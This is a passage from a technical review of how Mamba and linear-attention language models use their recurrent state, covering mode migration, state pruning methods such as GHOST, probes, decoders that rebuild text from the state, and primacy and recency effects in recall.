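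Starting values can also waste state. A Mamba-1 memory without its short convolution failed to learn the recall task with 16 to 256 state entries, and its effective state-size before training barely grew as the state did. By testing a hybrid of the two designs, Parnichkun and colleagues traced the problem to the usual starting values of A, which are −1, −2, −3 and so on. When the token's projected signal is zero, entry n of the hybrid has a decay of 2^(−n), so entry 16 keeps 0.0015% of its contents at each step. Dividing the values of A by 1,000 raises this to 98.9%, and larger divisors improved recall in models with the same state size.

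In hybrids of gated linear attention and softmax attention, accuracy rose and fell with the highest effective state-size among the attention layers. Effective state-size also varied in the recurrent layers, but accuracy did not change with it. This matches Afendulev and colleagues' finding that attention handles exact lookup in hybrid language models. A small effective state-size in a hybrid's recurrent layer is therefore not necessarily a defect.

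### Delimiters in language models

Some earlier context becomes irrelevant when a text changes subject. To test how this affects state use, Parnichkun and colleagues used short sentences about mangoes, giraffes, typewriters and Jupiter, separated by a special end-of-text token. In Falcon Mamba 7B, a Mamba-1 language model, effective state-size dropped at each one of these tokens. The drops were much smaller when a full stop replaced the special token. In attention models of similar size, the choice of separator made little difference.

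The team then trained four language models, each with a billion parameters, under identical conditions. The table gives the lowest threshold at which the drops became visible.

| Design | Decay | Lowest threshold with visible drops |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | None, keeps all tokens | 0.01 |
| Gated linear attention | Computed from the input | 0.1 |
| Weighted linear attention | Learned but fixed | 1 |
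| Linear attention | None | No drops seen |

The models ranked in the same order at predicting recall tokens, the measure used in *Zoology*, although the first three had similar overall perplexity. Parnichkun and colleagues conclude that adjusting state use to the input is a key mechanism for recall.

With only four models, other differences between the designs could produce the same order. The thresholds are also hard to compare because linear attention's weights, unlike those of softmax attention, have no fixed total. A threshold that removes weak links in one design may remove nothing in the other.

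A drop in rank at a delimiter doesn't show that the model has erased anything. Softmax attention had the clearest drops, yet its cache still contained every earlier token. The block includes how later tokens read the past, so its rank also falls when those tokens stop using content that is still there. In Falcon Mamba, the drop could reflect erasure, a change in reading, or both. The decay values at the delimiter would help to tell these apart, since only low values remove old content from the state.

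### The rank of the state itself

Linear attention and Gated DeltaNet store a matrix, so researchers can also compute the effective rank of the state directly. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) divides this rank by the highest rank the matrix could have. The result, called rank utilization, is 1 when the state spreads its energy evenly over all directions. *SPARE* (2026) examined 192 heads with 256 × 256 states, on ordinary text and a retrieval task. The effective ranks were mostly far below 256 and varied widely between heads.

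This measure can differ from effective state-size. If a linear attention head stores ten perpendicular keys, all with the same value, its state is the outer product of that value and the sum of the keys, which has rank 1. But with varied later queries, its effective state-size is 10, because the keys point in ten separate directions.

A low rank also doesn't mean the design can't store more. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares four designs, including Gated DeltaNet. When they were trained directly on recall, the number of associations they retrieved grew roughly linearly with state size. Ordinary language-model training didn't reliably produce this ability, but changes to the last 20% of that training improved recall without enlarging the state.

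### An exact split into modes

A rank counts directions but doesn't show which of a layer's own modes carry the output. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, a single-author preprint from July, measures this for Mamba-1. The transitions are diagonal, so the output of a channel is a plain sum. With g_t for the gate, mode n contributes

m_(t,n) = g_t C_(t,n) x_(t,n)

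and the only other term is the direct path from the current input. Removing a mode from the output leaves the other modes unchanged, because B_t, C_t and Δ_t depend on the layer's input and not on its state.

To find the cost of removing several modes, Bhattacharya multiplies the contributions of each pair of modes at every token and adds up the products over a stretch of text:

G_(n,k) = Σ_t m_(t,n) m_(t,k)

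These sums form the Gram matrix. The squared error from removing a set of modes is the sum of all the entries of G whose row and column both belong to the set. For example, let three modes contribute the following over two tokens:

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The diagonal of G holds the energies of the modes, which are 5, 5 and 2. Because G_(1,2) is −5, removing modes 1 and 2 together gives an error of 5 + 5 − 5 − 5 = 0, while removing modes 1 and 3 gives an error of 5 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 13. A ranking by energy would still remove mode 3 first. The Gram matrix accounts for cancellation between modes, which the LAST and AIRE-Prune scores omit. With 16 modes, it has 136 different entries, which are enough to compute the error for any of the 65,536 possible subsets.

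Bhattacharya checked the calculation by comparing the reconstructed layer outputs with those of the reference software, and for Mamba-1 they matched to within 2.3 parts in 10 million. He also removed modes in running layers and compared the error with the prediction in 4,464 cases. The median deviation was about one part in a million according to the main text, and half that according to the abstract. This second check removes modes using the same split as the calculation, so it mainly confirms that the code is correct. Neither check covers the effect on later layers, whose inputs change once an earlier layer loses modes.

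### Mode migration

If the same modes always carried a layer's output, one could choose them once and remove the rest. Bhattacharya tested this on 96 windows of 1,024 tokens, split equally among English prose, code and technical text. For each channel, he used half of the windows to choose a fixed set of the 8 modes with the most energy. On the other half, he compared the error from keeping this fixed set with the error from keeping the 8 modes with the most energy in each window. The gap ratio is the error with modes chosen for each window divided by the error with the fixed set, so a ratio of 1 means that the fixed set does equally well.

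At the most affected layer of each model, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the fixed set had about twice the error. This held for Mamba-1 models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, for Falcon Mamba 7B and for two Mamba-2 models. Bhattacharya calls the change in the leading modes "migration". It varied widely across layers, and in the smaller Mamba-1 models it was strongest about 60–75% of the way through the network and nearly absent in the last layers. The layers with strong migration also spread their output over five to eight modes, compared with about two at the ends of the network.

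A ratio below 1 does not by itself establish migration. The per-window set has an advantage because it is chosen on the same text used to test it, and Bhattacharya proves that, ignoring interactions between modes, it can never do worse than the fixed set. Random variation between windows would therefore also push the ratio below 1.

He also measured how much the set of modes changed, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. In the 130-million-parameter model, the median distance was 0.29 between windows from different domains and 0.22 between two halves of the same window. For sets of 8 modes, these distances correspond to about 6.6 and 7.0 shared modes, so most of the set stays the same even between domains.

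Sets from different domains differed more than sets from the same domain in all 368 layers of the eight models, but the effect is small. In the pilot, the distance between domains was 1.28 times the distance within them, below the threshold of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had preregistered. He therefore treats the count as supporting evidence and relies more on the error and on experiments that change the layer.

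### Freezing B, C and Δ

To find out what causes migration, Bhattacharya replaced B_t, C_t and Δ_t in turn with their averages over the texts and remeasured the gap ratio. The Mamba-1 column gives the median over the layers with strong migration, and the other two columns give it over all layers.

| Signal frozen | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
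| B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With B frozen, the fixed set does almost as well as the per-window set. The per-window set is still chosen and tested on the same text, but it lowers the ratio only to 0.96. That advantage therefore can't explain most of the original gap, which must come from something that B changes from text to text.

Freezing Δ makes almost no difference because all the modes of a channel share it. Δ scales what is written to every mode equally. It affects their decays differently, but only in a fixed pattern. For modes with A = −1 and A = −16, a step of 0.01 gives decays of 0.99 and 0.85, and a step of 0.1 gives 0.90 and 0.20. A larger step always shortens the memory of the fast mode more. Unlike B_t, which has a separate value for each mode, Δ can't favour a mode in the middle over its neighbours on both sides. Δ could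 still influence the choice indirectly, by giving some tokens' writing patterns more weight in the state, but the table suggests that this matters little.

None of this makes Δ unimportant for memory, since the gap ratio concerns only which modes carry the output.

In Bhattacharya's control, which froze C and Δ and let only B vary, the ratio was 0.87, only about a third of the way from 0.96 to 0.70. This result supports a weaker claim than his, that B is largely sufficient for migration, because much of the migration seems to need writing and reading to vary together.

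The slowest modes moved in and out of the leading set most often. Bhattacharya measures this as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of windows in which a mode belongs to the set. The value was about 0.28 for fast modes, which corresponds to membership in roughly 92% (or 8%) of windows, and about 0.78 for the slowest tenth, which corresponds to roughly 73% (or 27%). Slow modes accumulate input from many tokens, so their contents depend more on the particular text. A test on one kind of text could therefore make a slow mode look unnecessary even though it matters for another kind.

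### GHOST and fixed pruning

Most methods for shrinking selective layers choose one set of state entries for all inputs. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) does this for Mamba-2, which has 128 state entries per channel. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model's states take up about 100 megabytes, and the hardware must read and write all of them for every new token.

GHOST runs the model on sample texts and scores each state entry by the average of its squared value times the square of the matching entry in C_t. Menezes and Kyrillidis present this as an approximation to balanced truncation. They use the state's size to measure how strongly inputs reach an entry, and C_t to measure how strongly outputs depend on it. But GHOST counts only an entry's effect on the present output, while full balanced truncation counts its effect on all future outputs. GHOST's score is in practice the energy that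 an entry contributes to the memory's output before the gate. Like other energy scores, it ignores interactions between entries.

GHOST removes the lowest-scoring state entries in one layer, then recomputes that layer's output before moving on to the next layer. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose perplexity was 13.17 with its full state. Two of the columns show results when only half of the score was used to choose which entries to remove.

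| Entries removed | GHOST | State only | C only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.24 | 13.26 | 13.37 | 13.52 |
| 30% | 13.51 | 13.64 | 14.23 | 15.04 |
| 50% | 14.23 | 14.56 | 16.16 | 17.77 |
| 70% | 16.16 | 16.71 | 19.83 | 30.14 |
| 90% | 25.07 | 2,158 | 33.12 | 64.21 |

Ranking entries by the size of the state alone works nearly as well as ranking them by the full score until 90% of the entries are removed. Ranking them by the size of the weights that produce B and C works much worse. With 50% of the entries removed, it gave a perplexity of 29.34, worse than removing entries at random. Across the model's 6,144 entries, these weights had no positive correlation with the measured energy, so a reader can't find the active parts of a selective layer's state from its weights alone.

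Perplexity also understates the damage. With half the entries removed, perplexity rose by only about one point, but accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 65.6% to 51.8%. Accuracy on PIQA hardly changed (73.3% to 73.1%). Laughing Hyena showed the same pattern when its filters had too few modes. A competing gradient-based method kept 59.2% on LAMBADA, so GHOST removed some entries that mattered for this task.

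The multiple-choice mathematics test does not show what survived GHOST's pruning. Menezes and Kyrillidis argue that GHOST transfers well to new kinds of data because the pruned model scored 25.7%, above the original's 21.4%, but guessing among four options gives 25%, and the model pruned by weight size also scored 25.7%. GHOST only sets entries to zero, and the model would run faster only if they were removed.

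### Choosing modes for each window

Migration suggests that keeping a different set of modes for each input could preserve more of a model's performance than keeping any fixed set. Bhattacharya estimated how much more by running each window twice. The first run measured the energy of every mode in that window, and the second used only the half with the most energy. The table compares the resulting perplexities with those for three fixed sets.

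| Model | All modes | Fixed, by energy | Fixed, Hankel-based | Fixed, LAST | Chosen per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 14.52 | 25.78 | 11.84 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 7.64 | 8.41 | 6.66 |
| Falcon Mamba, 7B | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 | 4.44 |

The LAST column is weak evidence about the original method, because LAST was designed for fixed layers and Bhattacharya had to replace its worst-case gain with a score measured on text.

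The last column looks too good, since a model with half its modes predicts text better than the full model. The explanation is that the choice of modes uses the whole window, including the tokens that the model is about to predict. Each choice can thus carry some information about what comes next. Bhattacharya confirmed this by choosing the modes on the first 512 tokens of each window and testing on the remaining 512:

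| Model | All modes | Fixed set | Chosen on first half | Chosen on whole window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 10.37 | 12.19 | 11.69 | 10.14 |
| Mamba-1, 790M | 6.78 | 7.49 | 7.33 | 6.60 |

The advantage over the full model disappeared. Across the models he tested, choosing on the first half recovered 18–26% of the gain over the fixed set. He therefore presents the per-window result as an upper limit, not a usable method.

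Other realistic choices did worse. A choice based on the first 256 tokens recovered 2–6% of the gain, as did one fixed set for each of the three domains. The domain result is surprising, because a linear classifier could identify the domain from a layer's mode energies with 99.7% accuracy. But most of the variation that matters for prediction happens within a text, over a few hundred tokens, so an average over "code" or "prose" would hide it.

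The perplexities come from running the pruned models, because they can't be computed from the Gram matrix. The matrix gives the exact error within a layer, but the layer errors don't add up to an error for the whole model.

The split is less informative in Mamba-2, where a normalisation step after the gate mixes the modes, so the exact errors apply only before that step. All the entries in a head also share one decay, so rotating the state, with matching rotations of B_t and C_t, would leave every output of the recurrence unchanged but could redistribute the energy among the entries. The split therefore depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its state, whereas effective state-size does not. *SPARE* also reports limits to pruning by coordinate. If a state always lies along the diagonal between two entries, its rank is 1, but removing either entry loses half its energy.

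Bhattacharya also ran GHOST's published code on two Mamba-2 models, again removing half the state:

| Entries kept | Perplexity, 130M | Perplexity, 780M |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.30 | 8.07 |
| Half, chosen per window | 11.00 | 7.33 |
| Half, fixed by energy | 13.58 | 8.53 |
| Half, GHOST with his sample texts | 13.86 | 8.71 |
| Half, GHOST as published | 13.98 | 8.77 |

On machines with the usual fast software for Mamba, GHOST's published code silently skipped its measurements and removed nothing, so he had to force it to use a slower version. GHOST then did slightly worse than his own fixed set. He attributes the gap between GHOST and the per-window choice to GHOST's set being fixed rather than input-dependent, but that can't explain why his fixed set also beat GHOST's. GHOST may do worse because it must remove the same entry from every head in a group, even if some of those heads need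 it.

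## Decoding and altering the state

The energy of a mode and the effective state-size of a layer measure how much of the past survives. Researchers find out which information survives either by training a second model to recover something about the text from the first model's vectors, or by changing those vectors to see how the output changes.

| Method | A positive result shows | A negative result shows |
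|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the information | No weighted sum gives it, though it may be there in another form |
| Decoder | The state and the decoder's own knowledge of language are together enough to rebuild the text | The state lost the information, or the decoder failed to extract it |
| Resetting part of the state | The output depends on that part, or the reset disturbed something else | Other parts can do the same job, or the model doesn't use this one |
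| Swapping in a state from another text | The swapped part carries a difference between the two texts | The difference reaches the output by another route |
| Scaling | The information was present with the wrong weight for the task | The weight was about right, or the information was missing |

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of a vector's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The memory function is similar, with the input from τ steps ago as the target.

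A weighted sum can't extract everything a vector determines. If one entry is 1 or −1 depending on whether a door is open, and another does the same for a window, their product shows whether the two match, but no weighted sum does. The model may also never use the information a probe finds. For example, a linear classifier could identify a text's domain from Mamba's mode energies almost perfectly, yet choosing modes by domain hardly helped prediction.

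Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, trained probes on every layer of five language models. The models read either several documents and a question, or a list of random key-value pairs and one of the keys. The probes had to identify the relevant document or pair from the vector at the last token. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent at about 2,000 tokens.

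| Model | Type | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Transformer | 53.1 | 78.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 60.9 | 76.3 |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 41.7 | 55.7 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | State-space | 38.2 | 58.8 |

In all four models, an early or middle layer performed better than the last. Hoang and colleagues conclude that performance drops less from the best layer to the last in state-space models than in Transformers, but at this length it dropped more in Mamba-2 than in Pythia.

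Probe accuracy fell as the input got longer. For Mamba-2.8B, the last-layer probe went from 93.0% at 300 tokens to 41.7% at 2,000 and 36.7% at 4,000. Forgetting can't be the whole reason, because Pythia's accuracy also fell, from 95.9% to 60.9% at 2,000 tokens, even though its cache still held every token. A longer list also gives the probe more answers to choose from, which makes the task harder for any model.

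These probes read a layer's output, not its recurrent state. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, the output vector has 768 entries, while the state of one layer has 24,576. At the last token, the layer reads that state through a single vector, C_t, so the state may hold the answer even if a probe on the output fails to find it.

The study also measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of different tokens, which is 1 when they point the same way. In the Transformers it was high through most layers (about 0.9 and 0.7) and fell to 0.3 near the end. In Mamba-2.8B it stayed near 0.1 until about layer 40 of 64, then rose to 0.7. The late rise agrees with the over-smoothing reported for deep Mamba models. With random weights, token vectors were already similar in GPT-Neo but not in Mamba-2, so Hoang and colleagues attribute over-smoothing to design in Transformers and to training in state-space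 models.

Tokens can have high cosine similarity and still be distinguishable. The vectors [10, 1] and [10, −1] have a similarity of 0.98, but their second entries differ clearly. The Transformer probes were most accurate around layer 10, where similarity was high, so the tokens probably differed in a way like this.

### Rebuilding a text from the state

A decoder can test whether the state retains the whole text. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran a passage through a pretrained Mamba model with frozen weights. They then copied its final states, including those of the short convolutions, into a second Mamba, which they trained to reproduce the passage from the beginning. They trained a separate decoder for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens, using models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

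The table shows results for the smallest model, as an F1 score for the overlap between original and reconstruction (100 is perfect).

| Text | 4 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed text from The Pile | 98.6 | 66.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 99.9 | 41.6 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 99.7 | 65.3 |
| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 99.6 | 59.7 |

Hossain and colleagues also computed an omission rate for each kind of word, which is 1 minus the word's count in the reconstruction divided by its count in the original. On news text in 256-token passages, the smallest model omitted 50.8% of numbers and the largest omitted 22.7%, higher rates than for any other part of speech. Among names, those of organisations were omitted most often, at 35.8% for the smallest model and 12.3% for the largest.

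The state was large enough to hold a perfect copy. The smallest model's recurrent state has about 590,000 numbers across its 24 layers, while 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 4,000 bits. The losses therefore occur because the model did not learn to write and keep all of the information, or because the decoder failed to extract it.

Decay alone can't explain why numbers are recovered less accurately than other words. In any Mamba mode, a number and a determiner at the same position, followed by the same step sizes Δ, decay by the same factor. The difference must come from how strongly the model writes each token to the state, how easily stored tokens are confused with each other, or the decoder.

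The decoder could well explain these differences in omission rate, because it is itself a language model. It can restore a missing "the" from grammar, but not a missing 42. A low omission rate may therefore mean only that a word is easy to guess. Hossain and colleagues found higher omission rates in passages with higher perplexity, which would be expected whether the state loses the words or the decoder fails to guess them. They acknowledge that decoder errors may contribute, and argue that the method reproduces earlier findings on length and model size. Giving the decoder the state of an unrelated passage would show how much it can guess, and subtracting that would bring the measure closer to what the state holds.

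On sequences of 256 random number tokens, the F1 score was 0.5 out of 100. Picking numbers at random from a list of 2,000 would have matched about a tenth of them, so the low score suggests a problem outside the state. The decoder was trained on ordinary text and may have failed on such unusual input, or the scoring may have been faulty.

Hossain and colleagues link forgetting to rarity in the training data. In a sample of The Pile, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, each distinct noun 30 times and each distinct determiner about 16,000 times. Rarity fits the pattern of forgetting at these extremes, but not for punctuation. Each distinct punctuation mark occurred 584 times, more often than the average verb (205) or adjective (130), yet punctuation was among the categories the largest model omitted most, after numbers. Many of the most-omitted tokens are also common, such as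 "4", "1", "with" and "and". A rare number can be made up of common tokens, and the number's rarity doesn't explain why the model drops those tokens. A token's predictability from its neighbours seems to explain forgetting better than its frequency does.

The study is inconsistent about where in a passage the decoder makes more errors. According to the text, the decoder lost tokens at the start up to six times as often as those at the end, but the caption of the matching figure reports more errors at later positions. Either pattern is plausible, because decay harms early tokens and a decoder that writes from left to right accumulates mistakes. The result therefore doesn't help determine whether Mamba's memory favours recent tokens.

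### Redundancy in a network that adds

An intervention avoids the decoder problem because the model's own computation uses the altered state, so no separate decoder is needed. Interventions have their own weakness, which is easiest to see in a network whose mechanism is fully known. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a small recurrent network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network has 256 state entries and applies tanh at each step.

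It represents each number a by the waves cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/113, for six values of k. After both numbers, the state contains cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)). Rangamani checked this by fitting those two waves to the relevant parts of the state, with errors below 2%. The output layer can then score each candidate answer c by

cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc) = cos(ω(a + b − c))

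which is highest when c is the right answer. Adding 113 to the sum changes nothing, because it moves every wave through a whole number of cycles.

Removing any one of the six frequencies from the output layer left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing several at once gave a different picture:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 6.2 | 0.9 |

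With all six frequencies removed, the network was guessing among 113 answers. Testing the frequencies one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. The same can happen with near-duplicate modes in a state-space layer.

The mechanism may not carry over to Mamba. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Zhong and colleagues in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for this same task. A layer with rotations, such as Mamba-3, could add the angles directly, but it might not learn to do so in training.

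### Locating facts

The early interventions on Mamba concerned facts learned in training, such as the capital of a country. The weights store these facts, so the state only has to carry what the model retrieves about the subject forward to the point where it answers.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used causal tracing, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Copying strongly affected the answer in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and in later layers at the prompt's last token. Transformers show the same two sites.

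The paper also inserted new facts by rank-one editing. In its simplest form, this replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

so that the vector k, which stands for the subject, now produces v, which stands for the new fact. Inputs at right angles to k give the same result as before. Success shows that a change at this site can control the answer, but the original fact may have been stored elsewhere, since a strong enough signal at one site can override another.

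Later studies moved beyond single facts. According to the review in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), researchers used ablations to trace how information flows between layers (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024; Endy and colleagues, 2025), searched for circuits common to Mamba and Transformers (Wang and colleagues, 2024), and tried to steer Mamba by adding vectors to its activations (Paulo and colleagues, 2024). Hoang and colleagues report that, in the work by Paulo and colleagues, simple probes recovered correct knowledge from models that gave wrong answers.

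### Scaling a bottleneck

Mohan and colleagues tried to improve Mamba by making some of its activations larger. They decomposed the parameters of the 130-million-parameter model into sparsely used parts and computed an entropy for each of its 24 layers. The entropy peaked at 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.04 in layers 0–18. They interpret the peak as a bottleneck that forces varied information through few parameters.

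Of the 768 activations in that layer, 668 varied strongly between texts. The team set each of these to zero in turn and measured how well the model predicted the next token. For 435 activations, this worsened the predictions by more than 2%, and the team then multiplied those by 5. For another 155 it made little difference, and the team multiplied those by 2. The model needed no retraining. The scores are in per cent.

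| Test | Unchanged | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack, 1,000 tokens | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Question answering | 66.7 | 76.0 |
| Aggregation | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Pathfinder | 60.0 | 74.0 |

Similar scaling raised the score for finding the planted item, or needle, from 87.7% to 91.0% at 1.4 billion parameters and from 90.4% to 94.5% at 2.8 billion. Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

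If the gain is real, the needle was already in the model's memory, because multiplying a layer's activations can't restore information its state has lost. It can only change how strongly later layers receive the information that remains. The model would then have failed to use information it still held, which no measurement of decay in layer 20 could have predicted.

Other results in the same paper cast doubt on the bottleneck as the cause. Deleting all of layer 20's activations raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0%, and zeroing only its 668 variable activations raised it to 78.0%. Deleting these activations together helped, and so did amplifying them, but deleting most of them one at a time hurt. Mohan and colleagues argue that the layer concentrates information too much and that either change relieves this. But an explanation that fits both amplification and deletion can't be used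 to predict which should work. The 590 scaled activations also make up 77% of the layer, which is a large share for a bottleneck.

The choice of scaling factor is based on small differences in next-token accuracy, which was 47.0% without scaling, 43.0% with a factor of 1.5, 47.4% with 2 and 48.5% with 5. The four-point drop at 1.5 suggests that noise is larger than the gain that decided the choice. The largest improvement claimed in the text is 17.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but the table that compares layers lists 72.5% both for the unchanged model and for scaling in layer 20. Scaling random activations lowered this score to 67.0%, so the choice of activations matters, but scaling the chosen ones only preserved the score.

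The team also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which scored 90% on the needle test. It combines seven changes, including several time scales and sparse attention, but the team didn't test them separately. Attention alone could account for better retrieval, so the result doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

### Primacy and recency

In any one mode of a Mamba layer, the first item in a list goes through every decay that a later item does, and more. If the layer writes and reads all items equally strongly, the first item can't have the largest weight in that mode. A channel can add modes with opposite signs so that the weight peaks at an intermediate lag, but the peak stays at that lag and wouldn't follow the first item as the list grows.

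*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested recall in Falcon Mamba 7B and a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read a list of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then a prompt such as "Mike likes". Across 50 lists for each position, the models were most accurate on statements at the beginning and end of the list, effects psychologists call primacy and recency, and least accurate on those in the middle. Primacy also appeared in the Mamba-2 models that favoured the first name in a text, though Mamba-Codestral-7B showed only recency.

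To find out where the first item survives, the team multiplied each state entry's decays from the start of the list to the end. They called a channel long-term if more than 70% of its entries kept at least 0.7 of their initial contents. In Falcon Mamba, these channels cluster in a few layers, especially layer 17. The team then took the three layers with the most long-term channels and set those channels' decays to zero at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, but zeroing the decays of the same number of random channels left it largely intact. In the smaller model, the team had to intervene more widely to get a strong effect.

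The comparison with random channels is good evidence that slow modes carry the first item, but it doesn't explain why the first item does better than the middle ones. A channel that keeps 70% of the first statement keeps at least 70% of every later one. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) reports an extreme case in one layer of a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. Three of the eight heads examined still kept over 99% of the first token after 8,000 tokens, which implies time constants of at least 800,000 tokens. Such heads retain all the items almost equally, so they give the first one no advantage.

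The experiment also does not show that the long-term channels specialise in early items. A reset at the first statement can erase only what the model has read by then, so it could hardly have harmed memory of the later statements directly. Resetting the same channels at a middle statement and then asking about that statement would show whether the model also uses them to remember items in the middle of the list.

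Slow and fast modes together do account for another of the study's findings. Random words between the list and the prompt lowered recall everywhere, but most of all for recent statements. Take the layer with the filter 0.9^k + 0.01 × 0.99^k and add 100 tokens after the list:

| Item | Weight before | Weight after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps back | 0.600 | 0.0035 | 0.6% |
| 100 steps back | 0.0037 | 0.0013 | 36% |

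The recent item loses nearly all its strength because most of it was in the fast mode, while what remained of the old item was already in the slow mode. The recent item is still the larger of the two, since decay can remove a recency advantage but can't turn it into primacy.

Selective writing could explain an advantage for the first statement in a list if the model wrote that statement more strongly than the rest. The study's evidence is indirect and partly inconsistent. Airlangga and colleagues recorded the step size Δ on artificial sequences that repeat a token every 2 to 64 positions. Frequent repetition went with a smaller average Δ and hence slower forgetting, yet they also use Δ to explain why lists that repeat one verb are forgotten faster in the middle. The caption for their layer-by-layer plot gives the opposite trend. The sequences without repetition had the largest average Δ and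 the strongest contributions from early positions, although the faster decay alone would predict the weakest. Stronger writing may be the reason, since larger steps also strengthen writing, but an average over all channels can hide slow ones that behave differently. None of these measurements compares the first statement of a list with the others.

Airlangga and colleagues also cite Morita (2025), who found strong primacy in S4 models with certain initial values of Δ. S4's parameters are the same for every input, so primacy doesn't require selective writing.

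Mamba normally begins with a state of zeros. Filling the state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1 instead improved recall of the middle statements and flattened the curve. Starting from an empty state therefore seems to favour the first items. A single linear state shouldn't produce this effect, because it adds up its contents and the order of addition doesn't protect any of them. But several layers together can. When the first statement reaches the upper layers, the lower ones have nothing else in memory to mix into it, so the upper layers store a clean copy. Every later statement arrives mixed with traces of those before it.

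On this evidence, slow modes explain how the first item survives, and the interaction of several layers is probably why it is recalled better than items in the middle. An intervention supports the first claim, while the second rests on one altered starting state and an inference from how the layers stack. The second claim could be tested by replacing the upper layers' input at a middle statement with the input the same statement produces at the head of a list. If recall depends on a clean copy, that statement should then be recalled as well as the first.
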